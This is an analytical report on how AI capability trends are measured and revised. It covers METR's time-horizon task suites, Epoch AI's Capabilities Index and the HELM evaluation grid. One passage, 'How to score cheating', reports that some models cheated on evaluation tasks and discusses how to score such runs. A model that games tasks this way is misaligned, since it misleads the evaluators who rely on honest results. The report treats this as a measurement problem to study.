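METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals. GPT-4 1106 is an exception, since its new estimate of 3.6 minutes is below the old lower bound of 4.0. Comparing the estimates with the old intervals is a weak check, though, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks and the two suites share many tasks.

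The size of the changes may be related to the models' old horizons. Opus 4, o3 and GPT-5 all had old horizons between one and four hours, and their values rose by 18% to 55%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was just below that range and Opus 4.5 just above it, and both changed much less. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post about the old suite, had identified this range as the suite's weakness, with only 14 tasks between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours and none of the six between two and four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. With so few tasks, the old horizons of models in this range depended on a handful of results, so large revisions are unsurprising, but five models are too few to confirm that this is the cause.

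The gap between the two GPT-4 versions also narrowed. On the old suite, GPT-4 1106 had a horizon 57% longer than GPT-4 0314, while on the new suite the difference is 3%. The gap narrowed at the top of the range too, where Opus 4.5's horizon went from 2.1 times GPT-5's to 1.5 times. The new suite therefore shows less progress within both pairs, even though it shows faster progress overall.

METR's headline values combine the effects of repairing tasks and adding new ones. Separating the two would be useful because only the repairs could reveal errors in METR's earlier assessments. METR has published data for both suites, so anyone could separate them by refitting the horizons using only the 102 unchanged tasks, then adding the altered tasks and finally the new ones.

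### What happened to the trend

METR compared doubling times, in days, over three periods.

| Models included | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196, using old values before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under the new version. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, which makes progress 26% faster when measured in doublings per year.

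The agreement over the full period is weaker evidence than it seems, because both trends use the same values for the earliest models. METR didn't re-run any model from before 2023, so it combined the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new values for later models. These three models strongly affect a trend line that starts in 2019. METR also notes that the combined trend fits a straight line slightly less well. The average growth rate can stay the same even when growth is slower up to GPT-4 and faster after it.

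#### The arithmetic of two endpoints

The effect of the re-runs is easier to see with just two models. OpenAI released GPT-4 0314 on 14 March 2023, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, 986 days later. The number of times the time horizon doubled between them is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their horizons.

| GPT-4 0314 | Opus 4.5 | Doublings | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
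| Old, 5.4 min | Old, 289 min | 5.7 | 172 |
| New, 3.5 min | New, 320 min | 6.5 | 151 |
| Old, 5.4 min | New, 320 min | 5.9 | 167 |

The new suite adds 0.77 doublings to the growth in time horizon between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The lower estimate for GPT-4 accounts for 0.63 of them and the higher estimate for Opus 4.5 for 0.15 (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). About four fifths of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from re-estimating a model that was almost three years old.

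The last row of the table shows the result without the re-run. If METR had tested only new models on the new suite and kept the old GPT-4 value, the doubling time would have fallen from 172 to 167 days, hiding most of the effect of changing the tasks. Mixing the values would not have made the result more accurate, because the two horizons would have been measured on different task suites.

METR fits its trends to all the models that advanced the frontier, not just the endpoints. The fitted doubling time since 2023 fell by 34 days, while the doubling time calculated from the endpoints alone fell by 20 days. The other 14 days must come from the models in between and from differences in which models METR included. The number of state-of-the-art models with estimates fell from 17 to 11.

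### Separating the software from the tasks

METR changed the tasks and the software at the same time, so we cannot tell from the January values alone which change affected the horizons. To find out, METR ran five models on the old tasks under both Vivaria and Inspect, and three of those models on the new tasks under both. The horizons are again in minutes.

| | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
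|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | | |

On the old tasks, two models have longer horizons under Inspect and three have shorter ones. When METR compared each model's scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, although each model's confidence intervals for the horizon under Vivaria and Inspect overlap heavily. This paired test can detect smaller differences because both runs use the same tasks, so it doesn't matter which tasks are in the suite.

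METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold and prompts got slightly better performance from these two models, but doesn't know why. It found little sign that particular tasks were responsible. More tasks had higher scores under Vivaria (51) than under Inspect (31), but only three of the differences were statistically significant. With so many tasks, a few would be significant by chance.

METR concludes from these results that most of the changes come from the new tasks and random variation between runs, and relatively little from the software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon stays between 56 and 59 minutes in all four combinations. For o3, the estimated effect of each change depends on which is made first. Changing the software first lowers its horizon by 17%, and changing the tasks then raises it by 53%. Changing the tasks first raises the horizon by 23%, and changing the software then raises it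 by only 3%. This is the same ambiguity as in the invented example with two models and two tests, except that here the second factor is the software.

GPT-4o fits METR's conclusion least well. Its horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 5, and on a logarithmic scale the software accounts for about 70% of that fall if it changes before the task suite and 30% if it changes after. Neither share is small, though both are rough because METR rounds the new-suite values to whole minutes.

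The move from Vivaria to Inspect may matter for the GPT-4 values that have a large effect on the trend. If the new value for GPT-4 0314 comes from the GPT-4-32k-0314 run, its 35% fall can hardly be due to Inspect, because METR did that run on Vivaria. GPT-4 1106 is not among the models that METR exempted from the move. If it is as sensitive to the scaffold as GPT-4o, the change of software explains part of its 57% fall and part of why the gap between the two GPT-4s disappeared. This is a guess, because METR didn't publish a comparison for GPT-4 1106.

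### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026 METR revised the horizons again. Unlike the January re-run, this was a refit, so no model was run again. METR's fitting procedure had included a regularisation penalty on large values of β, which was strong enough to make every fitted curve slightly too shallow. METR made the penalty negligible and recomputed the horizons from stored scores.

The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. It moved weak and strong models in opposite directions, because most of the suite's tasks are easy for a strong model and hard for a weak one. Suppose that a strong model passes 80% of one-hour tasks. With β = 1 its curve reaches 50% at four hours, and with a shallower β of 0.8 it gets there only at about 5 hours 40 minutes. A weak model that passes 20% of one-hour tasks has a horizon of 15 minutes with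 β = 1 and less than 11 minutes with β = 0.8. A curve that is too shallow therefore flatters strong models and penalises weak ones. (A real fit doesn't hold one point fixed like this, but the direction is the same.)

The mistake made recent models' horizons too long and older models' too short, so it also made progress look somewhat faster. In the endpoint example, lowering Opus 4.5's new horizon by the full 20% would remove about a third of a doubling and lengthen the doubling time from 151 to 159 days. The true effect on that pair is probably different, because 20% is the largest reduction for any recent model and correcting the mistake should also raise GPT-4's horizon a little.

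METR tried other ways of fitting the same scores. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the alternatives, METR repeatedly left out one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the omitted results. A logistic curve with the same β for every model predicted them best. With a shared β, older models' results help to estimate a new model's horizon, but each new model also shifts the older models' horizons slightly, even when nobody has re-run them.

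A refit is also easy to miss. Someone who copied one time horizon from METR's website in February and another in April could be comparing numbers from two different analyses of the same task suite.

### Was progress really faster?

Some readers took the January release as news about AI progress itself. *METR Time Horizons*, a post subtitled "Now 10x/Year", contrasts a tenfold yearly increase in horizons with an increase of about threefold before 2024, and connects it to forecasts that artificial general intelligence will arrive soon. A tenfold yearly increase means a doubling every 110 days. This is almost exactly the old suite's figure for the period since 2024, so the same claim could already have been made from the old data.

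METR's doubling times convert to about 1.9 doublings per year for the full series since 2019. For the period since 2024, they convert to 3.4 on the old suite and 4.1 on the new one. Around two thirds of the apparent acceleration was therefore already present on the old suite, and the new suite added the other third. The evidence for a recent speed-up doesn't depend on the re-runs, but the estimated size of the speed-up does. METR gives no confidence interval for the trend since 2024 on either suite, and a period this short contains few models.

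#### A different mix of tasks

METR thinks the new tasks' different mix of difficulty probably makes the suite measure a slightly different trend. It doesn't claim to have discovered that progress was faster than it first thought. It calls the change a natural consequence of updating the tasks without rigid selection criteria, and thinks the better suite is worth the loss of continuity. That explanation fits Costa's slope of about 1.2 between the two sets of horizons, which depends just as heavily on the two GPT-4s.

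*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, October 2026) suggests why those two models are so sensitive. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that difficulty for AI barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises almost linearly with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

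All the GPT-4 horizons, old and new, fall inside this flat stretch. A 5-minute task there is nearly as hard for a model as a 25-minute one, so GPT-4's horizon depends heavily on which tasks of that length the suite contains. The 0.63 extra doublings from the lower GPT-4 value also lie where a doubling takes the least improvement in a model, so on Fithian's account, most of the additional progress in the endpoint example represents little additional improvement. His finding doesn't show that the old value was right, since 5.4 minutes is in the flat stretch too.

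A few tasks can also shift the estimates for the most capable models. When METR left out the tasks with public descriptions and solutions, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. The main cause of Opus 4.6's drop was the removal of the five public tasks from RE-Bench, a set of long machine learning problems. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. They may reflect a particular strength in optimisation problems, which would raise the model's horizon less in a suite with a different selection of tasks.

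#### Uncertain human times

The new suite relies more on estimated task lengths than the old one. METR estimates that 80% of these are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates in a noisy set are usually too high, which can inflate the horizons of models that pass those tasks. METR tried to correct for the noise by adding more of it, measuring the effect, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by roughly 25% to 40% and had no substantial effect on models before Opus 4.5. METR stresses that these figures are very uncertain, but if they are even roughly right, the noise exaggerates the most recent part of the trend.

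*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, carried the uncertainty in human times through to its final results, including for tasks that no human completed. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time, which helps explain why the trend can be more reliable than the individual horizon estimates.

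Changing the task suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%, more than any of these adjustments to human times did. The choice of tasks, and perhaps of models, therefore affects the trend more than noise in the human times does. One possible exception, raised by ErnestScribbler, is that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded times would then understate how hard those tasks are for a typical professional, and the doubling time could be wrong. This can't be tested with the available data.

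#### Which models are in the trend

METR has published horizons for several models well behind the leaders, including some from DeepSeek and Qwen, and its stated policy is to publish any estimate it can stand behind for a public model. *How to game the METR plot* therefore goes too far when it also argues that METR adds models only when it expects them to push the frontier, which would help produce a smooth upward trend. METR does have limited capacity, however, and favours models that matter for assessing risk.

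The choice of which models to re-run is a more specific problem. On the old suite, Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes, compared with 94 for o3, and this was the longest in METR's table until METR added Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The January table has a new value for o3 but none for Grok 4. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had overtaken GPT-5 on the old suite, was also missing in January, though METR added it days later. With changes as large as GPT-5's 55%, models with similar horizons could easily rank differently on the two suites. A trend fitted to the models that led on the old suite can therefore miss one that would have led on the new suite.

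#### How to score cheating

Cheating complicates time-horizon estimates for the newest models but hardly affects GPT-4's. In June 2026, METR gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ in how they treat runs where the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures gives a shorter horizon than accepting their passing scores, and excluding them changes the data used to fit the curve. None of these choices is obviously correct, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

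The choice of how to score cheating changes the estimate for a model at the end of the trend line but not for older models that didn't cheat, so it also changes the slope of the trend. METR can at least keep the comparison fair by re-scoring the older models' stored runs under the same rule, but only if its reviewers look for cheating as carefully in the old runs as in the new ones.

The re-runs give good reason to think that the choice of tasks and models alone makes the doubling time since 2023 uncertain by several weeks. They don't establish that 131 days is a more accurate estimate than 165. For that, METR would need to define the population of tasks that both suites are meant to represent. METR acknowledges that the update highlighted the importance of this definition.

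### The longer suite of November 2026

Within weeks, the strongest models METR tested were passing most of the new tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the 1.1 suite as nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its time horizon. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artifact.

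In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

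The same article says METR's original plot showed a doubling time of four months, but the original figure was seven. Four months is close to the 131-day doubling time since 2023 that METR estimated with the 1.1 suite. The mix-up shows how easily commentators treat successive versions as one series, even when the evaluator labels them separately.

Older models will be harder to use to link this suite to the existing scale. GPT-4 would presumably fail every task that takes a person several days, so its results could not help place those tasks on the scale. The link has to come from models that pass some of the long tasks and fail others, which probably means models no older than the strongest of late 2025. When people grade open-ended work, a change in grading will also look like a change in ability if different reviewers grade the old and new models, or if the same reviewers become stricter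 over time.

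## Epoch AI's index built from overlapping test results

METR needs a working copy of every old model it places on a new scale, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, mostly reuses existing scores. No model has a score on every test in Epoch AI's collection, but enough models share tests for a statistical fit to put them all on one scale. The Rosetta Stone paper, by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method, and Epoch AI applies it to new data in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

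Two models can be compared this way even if they have no test in common. Suppose an old model took only test A and a new model took only test B. A model from the years between them that took both tests connects the two, because its scores show how much harder B is than A. The connection would be very weak with only one such model, so the method relies on having many.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

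The fit rests on one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%.

The index applies the item response formula for a single question to a whole benchmark, so MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions enter the fit as one average. Ho and colleagues chose averages because many benchmarks publish no results for individual questions. They acknowledge that, as a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit, even though the underlying answers would be the same.

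Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the public scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 more to do so on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore better separates models of similar strength, but over a narrower range of capability.

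#### Why the scale needs fixed points

The scores alone can't determine C, D and α. For example, a model with C = 2 has a predicted score of σ(1), or 73%, on a benchmark with D = 1 and α = 1. The prediction stays at 73% if 10 is added to both C and D, or if C and D are doubled and α is halved. Someone therefore has to choose the scale's zero point and the size of its unit.

Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. The ECI instead puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, originally at its medium setting, at 150. One unit on the paper's scale therefore equals roughly 24 ECI points.

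The index fixes the scores of two models at 20 points apart. The models came out 413 days apart, so the index rises by 20 points between their release dates, or about 18 points a year, regardless of the data. If new scores suggested that the two were closer together than Epoch AI had thought, their gap would stay at 20 points and the gaps between other models would widen. Epoch AI therefore treats the absolute slope of a trend as meaningless and interprets only changes in slope.

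### Where the scores come from

The paper's dataset has 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. The fit estimates 253 parameters, so there are about five scores per parameter. Ho and colleagues excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because a model's capability is hard to estimate from so few results. When they relaxed this rule, the overall results changed little, but more models received implausibly high or low estimates.

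Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions: FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. The other scores come from outside sources, which generally don't use the same scaffold for every model.

The index's equation has no term for the scaffold or the computing budget, so it can't fully separate the effect of better methods from that of more capable models. If developers test their newest models with better tools than they gave the previous generation, the better tools raise the newer models' estimated capability. Ho and colleagues reduce this problem, but don't remove it, by leaving out the many specialised agents built for SWE-bench Verified.

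When a model has several results on one benchmark under different settings, the index uses the highest. This reasonably approximates the model's best performance, but it favours models that people have tested more often. If four runs differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about one standard deviation too high.

Developers may also report only flattering results. Epoch AI responds that it includes its own runs and independent leaderboard results in the index regardless of how they turn out, which dilutes the effect of selective reporting. This protection is probably weakest for the oldest models, since Epoch AI took its scores on a set of older benchmarks from developers' model cards and technical reports.

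A single capability score per model predicts benchmark results fairly well. The predictions account for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. Ho and colleagues also compared the capability scores with METR's time horizons, which were not used in the fit. In a linear fit, capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Individual benchmarks with enough data typically explained 62% when used alone instead.

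### What changed in the current index

Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the index, three more than the paper used. In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry reported a larger change, a switch to Bayesian fitting. According to Epoch AI's page on Barry, the aim was to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly.

| | Ho and colleagues | Current index |
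|---|---|---|
| Method | Least squares, with a penalty on extreme values | Bayesian |
| Fixed points | WinoGrande | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 |
| Models included | Results on at least 4 benchmarks | At least 4 scores between 10% and 90% |
| Uncertainty | How far one estimate can move before the fit gets 5% worse | 90% credible interval |

Least squares finds the single set of values that fits best. The Bayesian version produces thousands of plausible sets, and Epoch AI reports each model's average along with the range that contains the middle 90%. It rescales each set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and the range for any other model describes its position relative to them.

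The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. The standard deviation of a score around its predicted value μ is

2s·√(μ(1 − μ))

where s is the benchmark's noise at a predicted score of 50%. With s = 10 percentage points, the expected scatter is 10 points in the middle of the range, 6 points at a predicted 90%, and 2 points at 99%.

The stricter rule for including models matters most at the ends of the scale. Under the old rule, a weak model could qualify with four scores near zero, which show that it is weak but give little indication of how weak. A model now needs four scores in the range where benchmarks can distinguish between models. Once a model qualifies, Epoch AI also keeps its extreme scores.

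The index also now gives one value per model, using its best results, whereas earlier editions listed reasoning settings separately. This makes the table easier to read, but it no longer shows how much of a model's score depends on longer reasoning.

### The pace of progress

Ho and colleagues found that scores for models that were the most capable at release rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or 13 ECI points. On the line fitted to capability and time horizon, this rate corresponds to a time horizon that doubles about every four months.

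Progress sped up partway through the period this average covers. When Ho and colleagues fitted a trend line with one bend, the fit was best with the bend in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. These rates are roughly 8 and 16 ECI points a year. Epoch AI found almost the same rates, about 8 and 15 points, in a later analysis with data back to December 2021.

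The latest estimate uses data from 1 September 2026, before the switch to Bayesian fitting. Epoch AI now fits one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to the rest, instead of splitting the trend at a date. The frontier among reasoning models has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among non-reasoning models. The ratio is now 2.3, up from 1.9, mainly because the slower rate has dropped.

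Models that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning also seem to have started improving faster at about the same time, which makes it less clear that reasoning models caused the speed-up, as the split by type of model suggests. In Epoch AI's table, the non-reasoning frontier rose from 126.2 to 130 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 3 points a year. It rose another 7.6 points by the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. Endpoints are a crude way to measure a trend, but a change in training that affected both kinds of model would also fit these numbers.

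Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) acknowledges that developers gave models more computing power for answering, used more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and had models write out their reasoning, all within a few months. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data and checked how well each predicted later models. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the ECI, but several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular rate or cause.

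#### How reliable the alarm is

Ho and colleagues hoped the method could give early warning if AI systems began to speed up AI research. They tested this on simulated data, where the true rate of improvement was known. A typical simulation covered ten years and included 600 models and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. At some point the models' rate of improvement doubled, and the program looked for a bend in the fitted trend.

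With moderate noise and all models speeding up, it detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise mattered most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long.

The alarm also often went off in simulations where progress kept a constant pace, with a false-positive rate that averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one in five chance that progress has doubled in speed, and that the alarm never misses a real doubling. With a 38% false-positive rate, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the alarm to flag cases for further investigation.

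The simulation assigned each model a random selection of tests, so older models were as likely to be run on a new benchmark as recent ones. In practice, evaluators concentrate on the latest models, so the real data have less overlap between generations, and detection would probably be slower than in the simulation. The historical speed-up of 1.95 would also have failed to trigger the alarm, because it was below the threshold of 2.

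### What the older models contribute

Measuring a change in the pace of progress means comparing two periods, so the result depends as much on the old models' scores as on the new ones'. GPT-4's score of 126.2 has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score were at the bottom of that interval, the frontier would have risen by about 7 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the later pace of 14 points a year would be double that. If its true score were at the top, the frontier would not have risen at all between those two models.

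The intervals for weaker models of the same period are wider still. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small open model from April 2023, has a score of 54 and an interval from 33 to 72. The interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, is only 3 points wide, partly because the model is close to GPT-5, where the scale is fixed, and partly because many similar models were run on the same tests.

The data from before 2023 are even thinner, and Ho and colleagues left those years out of their main analysis. When they added about 100 earlier scores, the average pace fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year, and the speed-up in 2024 fell from 1.95 times to about 1.7 times. In the longer series, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1, although the first step had seemed larger to many users. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed the second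 step less because many models came out in between, but they also warn that the early estimates are especially unreliable.

#### New tests that almost every model fails

Thin data cause a different problem at the top of the scale. Nearly every model scores close to zero on a new, hard benchmark, so the fit can't separate a very difficult benchmark from a moderately difficult one with a steep slope. If a model with a capability of 2.5 scores 2%, for example, the equation gives that result with a difficulty of 6.4 and a slope of 1, or with a difficulty of 3.8 and a slope of 3.

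| Capability of the model | Predicted score if D = 6.4, α = 1 | Predicted score if D = 3.8, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2% | 2% |
| 2.7 | 2% | 4% |
| 3.5 | 5% | 29% |

Testing a slightly stronger model hardly helps to choose between the two, because a difference between 2% and 4% could easily be noise. Only testing a much stronger model settles the question. For this reason, Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high.

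Running older models on such a test would add little, since they would score zero too. They are most useful on tests of medium difficulty, where they get a fair number of questions right and newer models still get some wrong, because those tests connect one generation to the next. The panel of models for an index like this therefore needs to change with the benchmark, whereas METR could give one set of tasks to models from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 because the tasks range in length from seconds to many hours.

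#### Old scores that change without a re-run

The fit estimates everything at once, so new data can change a model's score even if nobody has tested that model again. The paper by Ho and colleagues illustrates this with estimates made both with and without the scores from before 2023.

| | Data from 2023 onwards | With earlier data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 1.62 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 2.08 |
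| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 2.48 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 2.61 |

Adding the extra scores for older models reduces the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 by about 6%, from 1.05 units to 0.99. The change moves weak models up and strong models down, which slightly flattens the trend.

Revisions between public editions of the ECI can be larger. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 nano 138.8 points at its high reasoning setting in an earlier edition, and 141.1 in the September 2026 edition. At 14 points a year, the difference equals about two months of frontier progress. Refitting explains only part of it, because the later edition gives each model a single value based on its best results, and GPT-5 nano may also have gained new scores. Comparisons between models should therefore use figures from the same edition.

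### One number for many skills

The equation assumes that a more capable model will do better on every test, which Ho and colleagues show isn't quite true. Claude models score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models score higher than predicted on GeoBench. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found that two dimensions explain most of the variation. The second distinguishes models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

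Epoch AI partly addresses the objection to a single index by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In September 2026, an outside group fitted a version with four axes, which it named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. This version predicted held-out scores better than a single axis did, which supports the objection.

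However, four axes require far more data than one. The outside group treated each reasoning setting as a separate test-taker, and only 6% of its grid had scores. The fit converged on one set of axes only after the group added assumptions, including a mild expectation that each new release in a family improves on the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human comparison groups and 18 older or small models differently on the agentic axis. It is also awkward to assume that models improve over time when measuring how fast they improve.

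The benchmarks that most clearly define the legacy axis have no results for models released after mid-2024, so current models' positions on that axis come mostly from the assumptions. Running new models on these old benchmarks would fix this.

### Benchmarks chosen to suit the models

A harder objection is that the 2024 speed-up may reflect a change in the mix of tests. People design benchmarks to separate the models of their day, and many of the tests that appeared from 2024 onwards involve mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills developers were then working hardest to improve. If the mix shifts towards whatever models are getting better at, the index can show faster progress even though the average pace across all skills hasn't changed.

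In the first of two checks, Ho and colleagues randomly dropped some of the benchmarks and refitted the index 100 times. The average pace stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the trials. This suggests that the result doesn't depend heavily on any one test, but the check can't detect the shift towards reasoning, because the random subsets all share it.

The second check compared estimated capabilities on recent benchmarks that major developers report in their announcements with those on recent benchmarks they don't report. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two or three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks produced differences nearly as large, with p-values averaging 0.22. The result is no clear sign that developers tune their models to the benchmarks they report, though a check with 19 benchmarks could easily miss a moderate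 effect. It also provides little evidence about a shift over time, since all 19 date from 2024 or later.

Epoch AI ran a better test in its April 2026 report, looking for the speed-up in three other measures. It found the speed-up in METR's time horizons and in an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML, where a single straight line fits best. Epoch AI points out that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It adds that WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. It also cautions that the measures showing a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best.

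That caution amounts to accepting much of the objection. METR's result is the strongest evidence against it, because old and new models attempt the same tasks, although its scale is uneven in the range where models from 2023 and 2024 fall. Overall, the evidence supports a real speed-up in programming and mathematics, but doesn't establish one of similar size in other kinds of work.

The size of the speed-up also depends on the choice of a logistic curve. Ho and colleagues tried replacing it with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%, and the two predicted held-out scores about equally well. A rise from 85% to 95% takes the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 60% on the straight line, but about three times as much on the logistic curve. Such a change affects the ranking of models far less than it affects the estimate that progress is 1.95 times as fast.

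Testing models from 2023 and early 2024 on a wider range of later benchmarks would help show how much the choice of tests matters. Developers are well placed to do this because they control access to their own old models. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third party's page of notes, Anthropic already uses the index method to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Its version combines internal and external benchmarks. Unpublished tests are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders can't refit an index without the scores behind it.

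## HELM's grid of models and tests under common conditions

Epoch AI's index estimates how well a model would do on tests it hasn't been run on. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) used a more expensive method, running every model on every test. It published the first results from its project, HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), in November 2022 and stopped adding new ones in June 2026. During that time, CRFM replaced the tests several times, and each time it had to decide which older models to keep.

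### The 2022 grid

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 scenarios, each a task in a given domain and language, such as answering questions about English news articles. On the 16 core scenarios, it measured accuracy and, where possible, six other properties, including toxicity and robustness to typos. The other 26 scenarios targeted particular skills and risks. Every model received the same prompts, with five worked examples in each, and was scored on the same metrics. The whole grid took 4,939 runs.

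Until then, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, or about three of the 16, even counting tests by people other than its developer. The 2022 runs raised this to 96.0%, and technical problems with particular models explain the missing 4%. The gain is larger for pairs of models. Two models that have each taken a random 17.9% of the 16 scenarios will share about half a scenario on average, while at 96.0% they share nearly 15. (The real overlap before HELM was less even, because researchers favoured a few popular tests.)

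An invented example shows why the empty cells matter. Three developers each publish one score, shown in bold, and an evaluator then fills in the rest.

| | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **80%** | 55% | 30% | 55% |
| Model B | 85% | **65%** | 42% | 64% |
| Model C | 90% | 72% | **51%** | 71% |

Model A looks best and Model C worst in the published scores. All three scores were accurate, but each came from a different test. In the full grid, Model C does best and Model A worst on every test.

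Even when models had been run on the same test, their scores often weren't comparable. Some earlier HellaSwag results came from models trained on the task first, and others from models that were only given a prompt. Changing only the details of the prompt could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%.

In HELM's side-by-side runs of existing models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first for accuracy, robustness and fairness. Anthropic-LM, with 52 billion parameters, was in the top three on all of them despite being a tenth the size of Microsoft and NVIDIA's TNLG v2. Apart from some much smaller OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and Anthropic-LM were the only models in the grid trained to follow instructions, and Liang and colleagues suggest that this training brings broad advantages. TNLG v2 was less robust than its accuracy suggested. Its score on NarrativeQA, which asks questions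 about stories, fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the evaluators introduced typos and similar disturbances.

### Developers' scores and HELM's

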